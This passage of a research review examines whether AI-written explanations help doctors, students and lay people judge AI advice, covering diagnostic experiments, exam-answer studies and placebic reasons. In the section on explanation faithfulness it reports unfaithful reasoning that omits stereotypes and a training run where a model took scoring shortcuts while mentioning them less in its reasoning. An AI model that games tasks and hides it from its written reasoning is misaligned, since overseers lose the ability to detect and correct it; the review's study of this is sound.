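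The physicians were also reluctant to accept good advice. With AI, they put the right diagnosis first in about 33% of cases, although the AI was right in about 80%. Even if the AI was right in all the cases they got right, they ranked its correct diagnosis first less than half the time. They more often included it somewhere among their three answers. Some of their resistance to the AI's mistakes may therefore come from following it less in general rather than from recognizing when it is wrong.

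To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the same cases to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they missed every case the AI got wrong, and found more such people among the students than among the physicians. This measure is flawed because it also counts people who ignored the AI but didn't know the answer. A physician with an 11.5% chance of being right would miss two such cases 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885) even without seeing the AI's advice, and a student who knows less would miss both more often. The same flaw affects the finding that deferential people performed worst on their own, because less skilled people are more likely to miss the cases the AI got wrong and so be labeled deferential.

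With text explanations, though, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08), even when the AI was wrong. This could be useful even if the first diagnosis is no better, because a doctor who is unsure for good reason can order a test or refer the patient.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The best evidence in favour of written explanations comes from specialists working in their own field. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists, who had nearly 14 years of medical experience on average, to diagnose 20 patients. For each case, the radiologists received a short description and one or two scans, and typed a diagnosis in their own words.

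One group of radiologists worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more than those who saw the plain diagnosis, and 9.7 points more than those who saw the list. Neither of the other formats was significantly better than no AI.

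Spitzer and colleagues attribute the benefit to the radiologists' ability to check the reasoning and catch errors. The figures on how often they followed GPT-4's first diagnosis allow a test of this idea:

| GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
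| Diagnosis wrong, explanation right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Both wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning did much better than the list, but it had no advantage over the plain diagnosis, which is the better comparison for judging whether reasons help. Radiologists accepted about 30% of the wrong diagnoses with the step-by-step account and between 25% and 31% with the plain diagnosis. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, a faulty explanation should have put some of them off a right diagnosis, but they followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation was wrong. That last comparison is weak evidence because the cases differed, but it fits the dermatologists' ratings in the melanoma experiment, where poor text also worked well.

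A simpler reason for the better results is that GPT-4 was more accurate. It got 16 of the 20 cases right when prompted to reason step by step, compared with 15 with the plain prompt. The extra case is 5% of the total, and radiologists followed right diagnoses about 90% of the time, so it could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point gain in their accuracy.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. After they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists were still more accurate with the step-by-step format than with the plain diagnosis (p = 0.016). But when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with the step-by-step account, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain diagnosis. The researchers reply that this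 comparison excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. That is a fair point, but it leaves the claim about catching errors without clear support. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, because it had only 23 to 30 radiologists in each group and four or five wrong diagnoses in the two main formats.

The list of five had the most worrying result. Radiologists who saw it accepted a wrong first diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, even though doctors often list several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second on the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others, but that would not explain why they passed over a right answer already on the list.

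The radiologists found all the formats about equally helpful, so asking them which to use would not have given a hospital a reason to avoid the list format.

### Which differences could account for the disagreement?

| | Hospital clinicians | Lay people | Primary care physicians | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Rate the likelihood of three diseases | Choose between mole and melanoma | Name a skin disease | Name a disease from scans and a description |
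| Bad advice | 3 of 6 predictions came from biased models | 2 of 12 | About 2.5 of 12 | 4 of 20 with step-by-step reasoning |
| Explanation | Heatmap | Text written to justify a given diagnosis | Text written to justify a given diagnosis | Reasoning written along with the diagnosis |
| Effect when the advice was bad, compared with a bare or plain prediction | 2.3 points more accurate (not significant) | 6.5 points less accurate | No clear effect | Accepted wrong advice about equally often |

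Explanations raised overall accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others, but none of these groups clearly became better at resisting bad advice (last row).

Expertise probably matters, but a medical degree is too crude a measure of it. The primary care physicians had medical training but could rarely name the skin disease they were shown. The radiologists were working in their own field, as were the hospital clinicians whom the biased models misled. Those clinicians knew what pneumonia looks like, but to recognise a model's bias from the heatmap, they also had to understand how an image model can go wrong.

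Other studies of specialists report small gains at best. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the images, but the gain from highlighting was not significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In an earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted the AI more and felt more confident when it gave explanations, but according to Xu and colleagues, their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly.

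How the researchers produced the text may matter more than who read it. Xu and colleagues fixed the diagnosis first, so the explanation could change only the reader's mind. Spitzer and colleagues let GPT-4 reason its way to a diagnosis, so the instruction to explain could change the diagnosis too. Only the first experiment isolates how an explanation affects the reader. Either effect could make a hospital's doctors more accurate, but a hospital that wants doctors to catch the AI's mistakes can't rely on an improvement that comes from the AI making fewer of them.

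The two experiments also used different baselines. The radiologists' 12.2-point gain is relative to having no AI, and their gain over unexplained advice was 7.2 points. For the primary care physicians, the text was 8.1 points worse than unexplained advice, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been a gain of about 4 points.

The studies also differ in how much the reader could verify. One of GPT-4's step-by-step accounts listed a woman's findings, a mass behind a long-blind eye and tumours in her liver, and concluded that she had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. A radiologist could confirm each finding in the scan or description and judge whether the findings supported the conclusion. Lay people could confirm that a mole was lopsided, but they could not judge whether that supported the AI's conclusion. The clinicians who saw heatmaps had little to verify,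 because they were shown a location without an argument.

Radiologists were therefore best placed to benefit from checking, which makes Spitzer and colleagues' interpretation reasonable. The main evidence against it is that wrong advice was accepted equally often with and without the reasoning. An experiment could settle the matter by giving radiologists identical diagnoses, half of them wrong, and varying only whether the reasoning was included.

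### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some gave their own diagnosis first, then saw the advice and answered again. Others saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered after the advice disappeared from the screen.

Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 points higher on average when the AI came first, but the difference was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that read language-model text. This suggests that doctors too can adopt a ready-made argument if they haven't yet formed their own view. The measure still counts people who simply didn't know the answer as deferential, but this matters less here because participants were randomly assigned to the two orders.

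Whether the human or the AI went first made no measurable difference to final accuracy. The gap was half a point for lay people and two points for physicians, well within the range of chance. Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they call them clear evidence for letting the human go first.

Having doctors answer before they see the AI's advice may also make good advice less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software whose suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. Both findings could be true, because a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may be harder both to mislead and to correct. The better order would then depend on how often the AI is right compared with the doctor. Asking for the doctor's answer first is easier to justify when the AI makes errors that the doctor is likely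 to recognise.

### When deference makes decisions fairer

Following an AI without much thought is risky when it is wrong, but it can help when the model is good. Xu and colleagues trained their classifiers to be about equally accurate on light and dark skin, because doctors and earlier AI systems often do worse on dark skin. Their melanoma model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles) of 85.2% on light skin and 83.1% on dark skin. An ordinary training method left a gap of 9.1 points between the two skin groups.

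When people used these models, the difference in their accuracy between light and dark skin shrank, from 3.3 points to 1.7 for lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 for physicians. These changes are small and very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the lay people's gap ran from 0.9 to 5.7 points before the advice and from −0.7 to 4.1 after it, so the reduction could be due to chance.

If the reduction is real, it didn't require anyone to think about fairness or understand the model. People who defer to a model make the same kinds of errors it does, so deferring helps patients with dark skin if the model is more accurate for them than the doctor is.

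Xu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues (2024) in which primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases with help from either a strong AI, which was right 84% of the time, or a weaker one, which was right 47% of the time. The strong AI narrowed the gap in diagnostic accuracy between light and dark skin, and the weaker one widened it. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians rely more on wrong advice when a case is hard for them, as images of dark skin often are. If so, the AI's quality would matter most for the patients whom doctors already diagnose least accurately.

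## Does a language model's written explanation help people judge its answer?

The heatmaps and bar charts in the medical and loan experiments came from tools that analyse a model's calculations. A chatbot usually writes its own explanation, in the same fluent prose as its answer. People can read this text without training, and it may contain facts and arguments they can check. But it may not describe how the model reached the answer.

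Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. For example, a student who copies an answer from her neighbour can then write a sound proof of it. The proof is a good reason to believe the answer, but it would mislead a teacher who wanted to know whether she cheated.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

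*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) tested models that reasoned step by step on questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. According to the summary in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026), stereotypes often influenced the answers, and the explanations justified those answers without mentioning the stereotypes. The models are old now, but their explanations left out what a reader would need to know to recognise discrimination.

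In Veldanda's own study, five models explained decisions that someone else had made. Each prompt described a person, such as a job applicant or a patient, stated the decision about them and asked the model to explain it. The prompts came in 80 pairs, and the two prompts in a pair differed only in the person's name or another sign of their group. The models also had to justify the opposite decision about the same person. An explanation written this way can't show what produced the decision, because the model had no part in it. Someone who reads a plausible reason for a refusal also can't tell that the same model wrote a case for approval.

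The study's main question was whether models explain the same decision differently to different groups. All eight measures, including length, tone and reading level, showed differences, with p-values below 10⁻⁶². But these tests used the size of each difference regardless of its direction, and a size can't be negative. They show that changing the name changed the text, but they provide little evidence about whether any group got worse explanations.

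Differences are smaller in the comparisons that track which group scored higher. Explanations about women were 17 words longer on average than those about men. Explanations about Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer separate reasons than those about Christians, but this result comes from only eight scenarios. Differences between White people and racial minorities were small and not significant. Software produced all the measurements, so the study doesn't show whether readers would notice any of these differences.

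Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that acted directly on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes took shortcuts to score well without doing the task properly. According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the unmentioned ones became about four times as common. Anyone relying on the written reasoning would have seen fewer warnings as the problem got worse.

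### Exam problems with an AI that is right half the time

These studies examined text rather than its effect on readers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether written explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the subject matter but rarely solve the problems.

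Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long reasoning trace before it answers. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned $0.25 for every correct judgment, on top of a fixed payment of $3. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer only
- the answer and R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer and a summary of the trace, written by another model
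- the answer and a one-sided explanation, for which the researchers told another model to explain why the answer was correct
- the answer and arguments for and against it, also by another model

The summaries resemble what the leading companies show their users, who usually don't see the full trace. The one-sided explanations resemble the text in the melanoma experiment, where a language model had to defend a diagnosis whether or not it was right.

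| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discernment | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

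In a study by Palod and colleagues, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4. People who saw traces were as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw arguments for and against. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against help people distinguish the two.

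The measure in the paper's title also needs care. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

When people saw only the answer, they accepted 58 right answers and 52 wrong ones, so false trust (the share of accepted answers that were wrong) was 52/110, or 47%. With traces, they accepted 75 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so false trust was 54/129, or 42%. Someone who accepted everything would score 50%, because half the answers were wrong.

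The answer-only group had the highest rate of false trust, so every kind of explanation lowered it. Palod and colleagues suggest that people who know little about the subject cannot judge a bare answer. That is plausible, but it is a reason to give them an explanation. In the researchers' table, both summaries and arguments for and against led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though summaries had a smaller effect. The researchers describe only the arguments for and against as doing this.

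People judged about 60% of answers correctly with either traces or two-sided arguments, but they made different errors. Those who saw traces accepted more answers, both right and wrong. The better format therefore depends on how often the AI is right, as it did with the melanoma explanations. If people keep accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, the two formats produce equal accuracy when the AI is right about 49% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, people would judge 69% of answers correctly with traces, 65% with two-sided arguments, and 57% with the answer only. With an AI that is right only 20% of the time, they would judge 56% correctly with two-sided arguments and 52% with traces. People would probably change their behaviour if they noticed how good the AI was, so these figures indicate only which format would do better, not by how much. The choice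 also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Accepting a wrong drug dose is usually worse than double-checking a right one, and where that is so, the errors people make with two-sided arguments are preferable.

### How certain is the advantage of arguments for and against?

The groups were small. The group shown arguments for and against accepted seven fewer wrong answers out of 96 than the answer-only group. In Palod and colleagues' regression, which allows for differences between people and between problems, arguments for and against led to more correct judgments than the answer only (p = 0.032) and to fewer accepted wrong answers than one-sided explanations (p = 0.017). In simpler comparisons in the same appendix, however, the 95% confidence intervals for both differences include zero, and the interval for accuracy runs from −2.6 to 17.0 points.

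The regression also doesn't compare traces or one-sided explanations with the answer alone, which the main conclusion requires. It compares the other groups only with the one that saw arguments for and against. A rough estimate from the published counts is that traces improve discernment by 15 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 34. The estimate for arguments for and against is nearly the same. Both may help, but the experiment is too small to show that either does.

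Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, so results on those four alone could have ruled out differences in difficulty between the groups. But the published results combine them with the four that varied from person to person.

Before each judgment, participants said whether they could solve the problem themselves. When they said they couldn't, they judged 46.7% of answers correctly with the answer only, 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, 56.7% with arguments for and against, 57.0% with a summary and 58.9% with a trace. The experiment was meant to imitate this situation, and traces did slightly better here than the format the researchers recommend. When people thought they could solve the problem with more time, they judged best with arguments for and against (64.0% correct). The groups were small even before this split, so the rankings are unreliable, but they don't support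 the idea that traces are especially dangerous for people who can't check the answer.

It is also unclear how the arguments against an answer would help. In one example, R1 correctly worked out an integral. The argument against its answer included warnings that someone might mishandle a substitution or forget a factor of one half, but it identified no actual mistake. Such warnings could apply to almost any solution. They may still remind people that a polished argument can be wrong, and when an answer is wrong, the model might find the real error. Palod and colleagues did not analyse how often it did.

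### Helpful, whether the answer was right or wrong

After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. This question is close to explanation satisfaction, and the published percentages are detailed enough to work out how often people said yes when the answer was right and when it was wrong:

| Explanation | Rated helpful when the answer was right | Rated helpful when the answer was wrong |
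|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 84% | 82% |
| Arguments for and against | 76% | 69% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 62% |
| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% |

People liked one-sided explanations best, and liked them almost equally for right and wrong answers. They were also mistaken about what these explanations offered, because the model that wrote them was given only the problem and R1's answer and had no information about how R1 reached it. The trace, which R1 wrote while working out its answer, ranked last.

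Ratings of the traces matched the quality of the answers somewhat better. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 89% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. When they didn't, they accepted 53% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones. So people were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they didn't find the trace helpful. Some of these traces may have been visibly confused, which would have warned people about the answer. But people rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

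Readers can judge a reasoning trace accurately and still misjudge the answer. Palod and colleagues cite research in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer, so a reader who finds a mistake in the trace may reject a correct answer.

### More persuasive explanations of a forecast

A careful reader can find a mistake in an exam solution, but a forecast about a person gives the reader less to check. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. They made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether they were right.

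One group saw only the AI's prediction. The other groups also read an explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The text appeared word by word, as it does in a chatbot, and people could answer only when it was complete.

The researchers had predicted that more persuasive text would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI more often with the neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The somewhat persuasive text had a similar but nonsignificant effect, and the extremely persuasive text had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

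Marusich and colleagues then analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. Without explanations, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. With explanations, they followed wrong predictions more often, and this increase was at least as large as the increase for right predictions. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation. The unchanged accuracy neither confirms nor rules out this pattern. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people accept 5 points more of both right and wrong predictions, their accuracy rises by only 2 points, which the experiment could easily miss.

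The contrast with the exam problems makes sense if explanations help mainly by giving readers something to check. Readers can check whether a step in a calculation is valid, but a paragraph about a student's absences and study time repeats facts from the table and adds an opinion about what they mean. Students who will pass and students who will fail may both have profiles that support a convincing paragraph. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the model, the length of the text and the feedback after every decision.

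People may appreciate a language model's written explanations even when these don't affect their decisions. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to turn feature-based and counterfactual explanations of an AI model's decisions into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the original explanations in at least 90% of cases. Those who read narratives made from feature-based explanations also tended to understand the AI model's reasoning much better, but this didn't change how often they agreed with its decisions.

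### Screening proposals for innovations

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied a real competition in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 proposals should advance to the next round. Some evaluators decided alone, some saw only an AI's recommendations, and some also saw a written rationale. The rationales increased evaluators' reliance on the AI, and there were signs that they led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

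An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, reports that the proposals were entries to a global health challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal on criteria that were either objective (based on checkable facts) or subjective. When it recommended failing a proposal on subjective criteria, evaluators followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. The 72 experts responded the same way as the 156 other evaluators.

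The rationale therefore had the most influence where evaluators had the least to check it against. That fits the forecasts, but following advice more often is not necessarily over-reliance. A subjective criterion has no right answer to show whether evaluators were wrong to agree, and GPT-4 may sometimes have pointed out a real weakness they had overlooked. The possible loss of promising proposals is more troubling, because others can still reject a weak idea in the next round, while a rejected idea may never get a second look.

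The earlier version also tracked mouse activity. When the model recommended failing a proposal on objective criteria, evaluators who clicked more on the recommendation were more likely to override it, especially when it came with a rationale. Closer reading may have exposed errors, or people who already doubted the recommendation may have looked harder for reasons to reject it.

### Deceptive explanations, sources and contradictions

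In the experiments so far, the models had no instructions to mislead. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately deceptive explanations, which changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Marusich and colleagues cite the study as evidence that misleading explanations can persuade people more than accurate explanations or no explanation.

One reason may be that a deceptive writer can leave out the facts that make a conclusion doubtful, while an honest one has to include them. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people report nearly the same trust in deliberately misleading explanations as in ordinary ones, so their own ratings would give them little protection.

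In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave people a language model's answers to general knowledge questions. According to the summary by Palod and colleagues, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A source leads to evidence outside the text, and a contradiction shows that at least one statement is false, so readers can use either to test an answer regardless of how well the model writes.

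However, training a model to write smoother explanations might remove contradictions without making its answers more accurate. Readers would then lose one of the few signs that something was wrong.

### From wrong answers to unjust decisions

These experiments measured whether people recognise wrong answers or how readily they follow advice. They did not compare fair decisions with unfair ones, so their results may not apply to judgements of fairness. In the case of the student who copied her answer, a sound proof is enough for a reader to judge whether the answer is right, but the reader has to know how she got it to judge whether she behaved fairly.

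Suppose a lender's model marks a woman down because she attended a women's college, and a chatbot explains that she has a short credit history and wants a large loan for her income. If both statements are true, she will find no mistake when she checks them against her records, and she may trust the decision more. Her checking can't reveal the unjust reason because the explanation left it out. This differs from an exam problem, where a full solution that reaches a wrong answer usually contains a faulty step that careful checking can expose.

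Veldanda's models could justify both a refusal and an approval on the same facts. A biased lender could therefore refuse one applicant, approve another who is equally qualified, and send both true and relevant reasons. Neither explanation would look suspicious by itself. Comparing the two applicants might reveal the bias, but each applicant normally reads only her own explanation.

Arguments for and against an answer might help someone contest a refusal, since the arguments against could mention, for example, that she has never missed a payment. But Palod and colleagues asked for reasons why an answer might be incorrect, and a decision can be unjust even when the prediction behind it is correct. Asking the model about fairness might address this, but its explanation could reveal the influence of the college only if the model had access to that information and included it.

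Scoring people by accuracy can reward bias, as in Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment. Marusich and colleagues included marital status among the facts they gave people for predicting income. Someone who overrode an accurate prediction because it seemed unfair to judge people by marital status would have lowered the group's accuracy.

The helpfulness ratings are more relevant to unjust decisions. Participants found one-sided explanations helpful for 84% of right answers and 82% of wrong ones, even though they were being paid to notice a mistake in each wrong solution. A loan applicant whose explanation leaves out the unfair reason has even less to notice, so a lender or regulator probably can't judge from her satisfaction with the explanation whether the decision was just.

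## Why can an explanation raise trust that the decision has not earned?

In the exam experiment, people found one-sided explanations about as helpful for wrong answers as for right ones, and in the bar-exam experiment, irrelevant charts raised trust in a racial rule. Researchers have suggested at least seven causes for such effects, and the right remedy depends on the cause. For example, a warning about empty reasons won't help a loan officer who would rather not know the real reasons for a decision.

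### Any reason may be enough

The simplest possibility is that people respond to the form of a reason and hardly notice its content. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports a test of this at a university copying machine in New York. An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to make copies and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others an empty, or "placebic", reason ("because I have to make copies"). The request counted as a small favour if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as a large one if the experimenter had more.

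| Share who agreed | No reason | Placebic reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people automatically agree to a small favour when given any reason, and think about the reason only when agreeing would inconvenience them. The groups were small, and the advantage of giving a real reason when asking for a large favour was not quite statistically significant.

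Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to AI in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Two of the ten people who saw no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of the ten who saw placebic explanations and all ten who saw real ones. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

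However, the placebic explanation did contain some information. Users were promised the best result if they took the recommended meal, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That reason is uninformative, but people without explanations never read the promise itself. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise.

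A larger experiment counts against the idea that form alone is enough. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) had 300 Americans rate how true ten health claims were, before and after seeing an AI's verdict on each. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts. Another also saw implausible reasons, which were vague, supported the opposite conclusion or discussed cats when the claim was about humans. A third saw the verdicts with plausible arguments written by ChatGPT.

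Averaged over the ten claims, 58% of people moved towards the AI's verdict when they saw no reason, 60% when they saw an implausible one and 69% when they saw a plausible one. Implausible reasons therefore had almost no effect beyond that of the verdict alone. An absurd reason is a harsher test than an empty one, because readers can notice the mistake in it. Before seeing the AI's verdicts, most people were right about three of the five claims that the AI got wrong. After reading plausible arguments, most were wrong about all three, whereas the verdicts alone did not change the majority view on any of them.

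### Feeling that one understands

People also overestimate how well they understand things. They feel they know how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it in detail, and then their confidence drops. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, also describes "knowledge shields", the arguments people use to protect an oversimplified understanding from correction.

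Chromik and colleagues tested whether AI explanations create an illusion of understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that people felt they understood less once they had to apply their understanding. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) adds that people who had felt they understood the system were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

The finding most relevant to unjust decisions comes from *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), in which people found an explanation easiest to understand when they understood what it stated but misjudged what it left out. An applicant can therefore understand every word of a refusal letter and still be wrong about what counted against her.

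The nutrition app results hint that an explanation needs little content to make people feel they understand. Eight of the ten people given placebic explanations felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten given real explanations and two of the ten given none.

The illusion of understanding doesn't account for every case, because some explanations make people feel they understand less. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people who judged loans with counterfactual explanations reported understanding the AI's information less well than people who saw the AI's output without explanations. Correll and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite mechanism for their bar-exam charts, in which so much detail numbs people into accepting that they can't fully understand the model. The evidence is also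 incomplete, since Chromik and colleagues' results show that people overrate their understanding, but not that they trust a system more because of it.

### Judging the model by its explanation

A halo effect occurs when one good or bad quality affects people's opinion of everything else, as when teachers take neat handwriting for a sign of good ideas. *Explanations Considered Harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "XAI halo effect" for the version that occurs with explainable AI (XAI). People may assume that a model is as good or as bad as its explanation.

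Two experiments show that explanations can make trust too low, but the evidence that they can make it too high is less clear. In Cabitza and colleagues' study, the AI's advice was accurate, but misleading explanations influenced participants so much that they failed to verify it. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust and Perceived System Accuracy*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

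The best evidence on excessive trust comes from *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations. When the AI was wrong, correct explanations misled people into agreeing with it. An explanation counts as correct here if it accurately describes an image, even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it, as with the lopsided but harmless mole.

*Painting the black box white* (2022), a study of people reading electrocardiograms, found little sign of the reverse effect, in which people rate an explanation highly because they already trust the AI. Readers' ratings of the explanations were strongly correlated with their trust at the end of the study but hardly related to their attitude at the start.

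A halo effect can't account for the radiologists, who followed GPT-4's right diagnoses no less often when its step-by-step reasoning was faulty.

### Reasons as a sign of respect

A refused applicant rarely knows how the lender treated anyone else, so she can't easily judge whether the outcome was fair. According to fairness heuristic theory, which the psychologists Allan Lind and Kees van den Bos developed, people in this position use the way an authority treats them as a shortcut for judging whether it will exploit them. They rely on what they can observe, such as whether it listened to them, was polite and gave reasons. This could be why the full explanation made Greenberg's factory workers more willing to accept their pay cut.

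If reasons work because they show respect, the same words should have more effect coming from a person than from software. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews two experiments that support this. In one, placebic explanations increased trust and reduced uncertainty when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had. In the other, by Lee and colleagues, placebic explanations made human content moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. The review also mentions a study in which placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. Respect is unlikely to explain this result, because participants were judging the classifier's output, not how it had treated them.

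Respect also does not fully explain how people responded to the German refusal letters. Case-specific reasons raised ratings of automated decisions even more than ratings of officials' decisions. People may have seen the reasons as a courtesy from the agency behind the software, or just found the information useful. Respect is even harder to see in the openly exploitative reason that participants preferred to no reason.

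### Saving effort

Another motive for advised users to accept an explanation is that checking a case takes work. An explanation might strengthen automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems, because reading about a decision can feel like checking it.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people using an AI tool to plan nurses' shifts. When the tool gave explanations, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan, which was what they needed to check. They liked the explanations, and four of them said explanations made them trust the advice or want to act on it. But the explanations had no significant effect on how often people accepted the advice or how confident they were. Even if people who check less don't accept more advice, they may be less likely to notice when something is wrong.

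Direct advice can replace thinking even without an explanation. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do* describes a game experiment in which the AI either recommended an action or only signalled that the situation deserved attention. Recommendations improved the immediate decision more, but the signals made players slow down and think, and those players made better moves afterwards.

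Giving up on an explanation can even be rational. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, model an explanation as a search for common ground. The explainer knows a number of concepts and tries them one after another until one turns out to be familiar to the listener. If every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

Expected attempts = concepts the explainer knows / (concepts both people know + 1)

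With 100 concepts, the search takes 20 attempts on average if the explainer and listener share four of them, and 50 if they share only one. The listener doesn't know how many they share, and each failed attempt makes it more likely that the number is low. A busy doctor will eventually, and reasonably, stop asking and either trust the system or ignore it, even though a good explanation exists.

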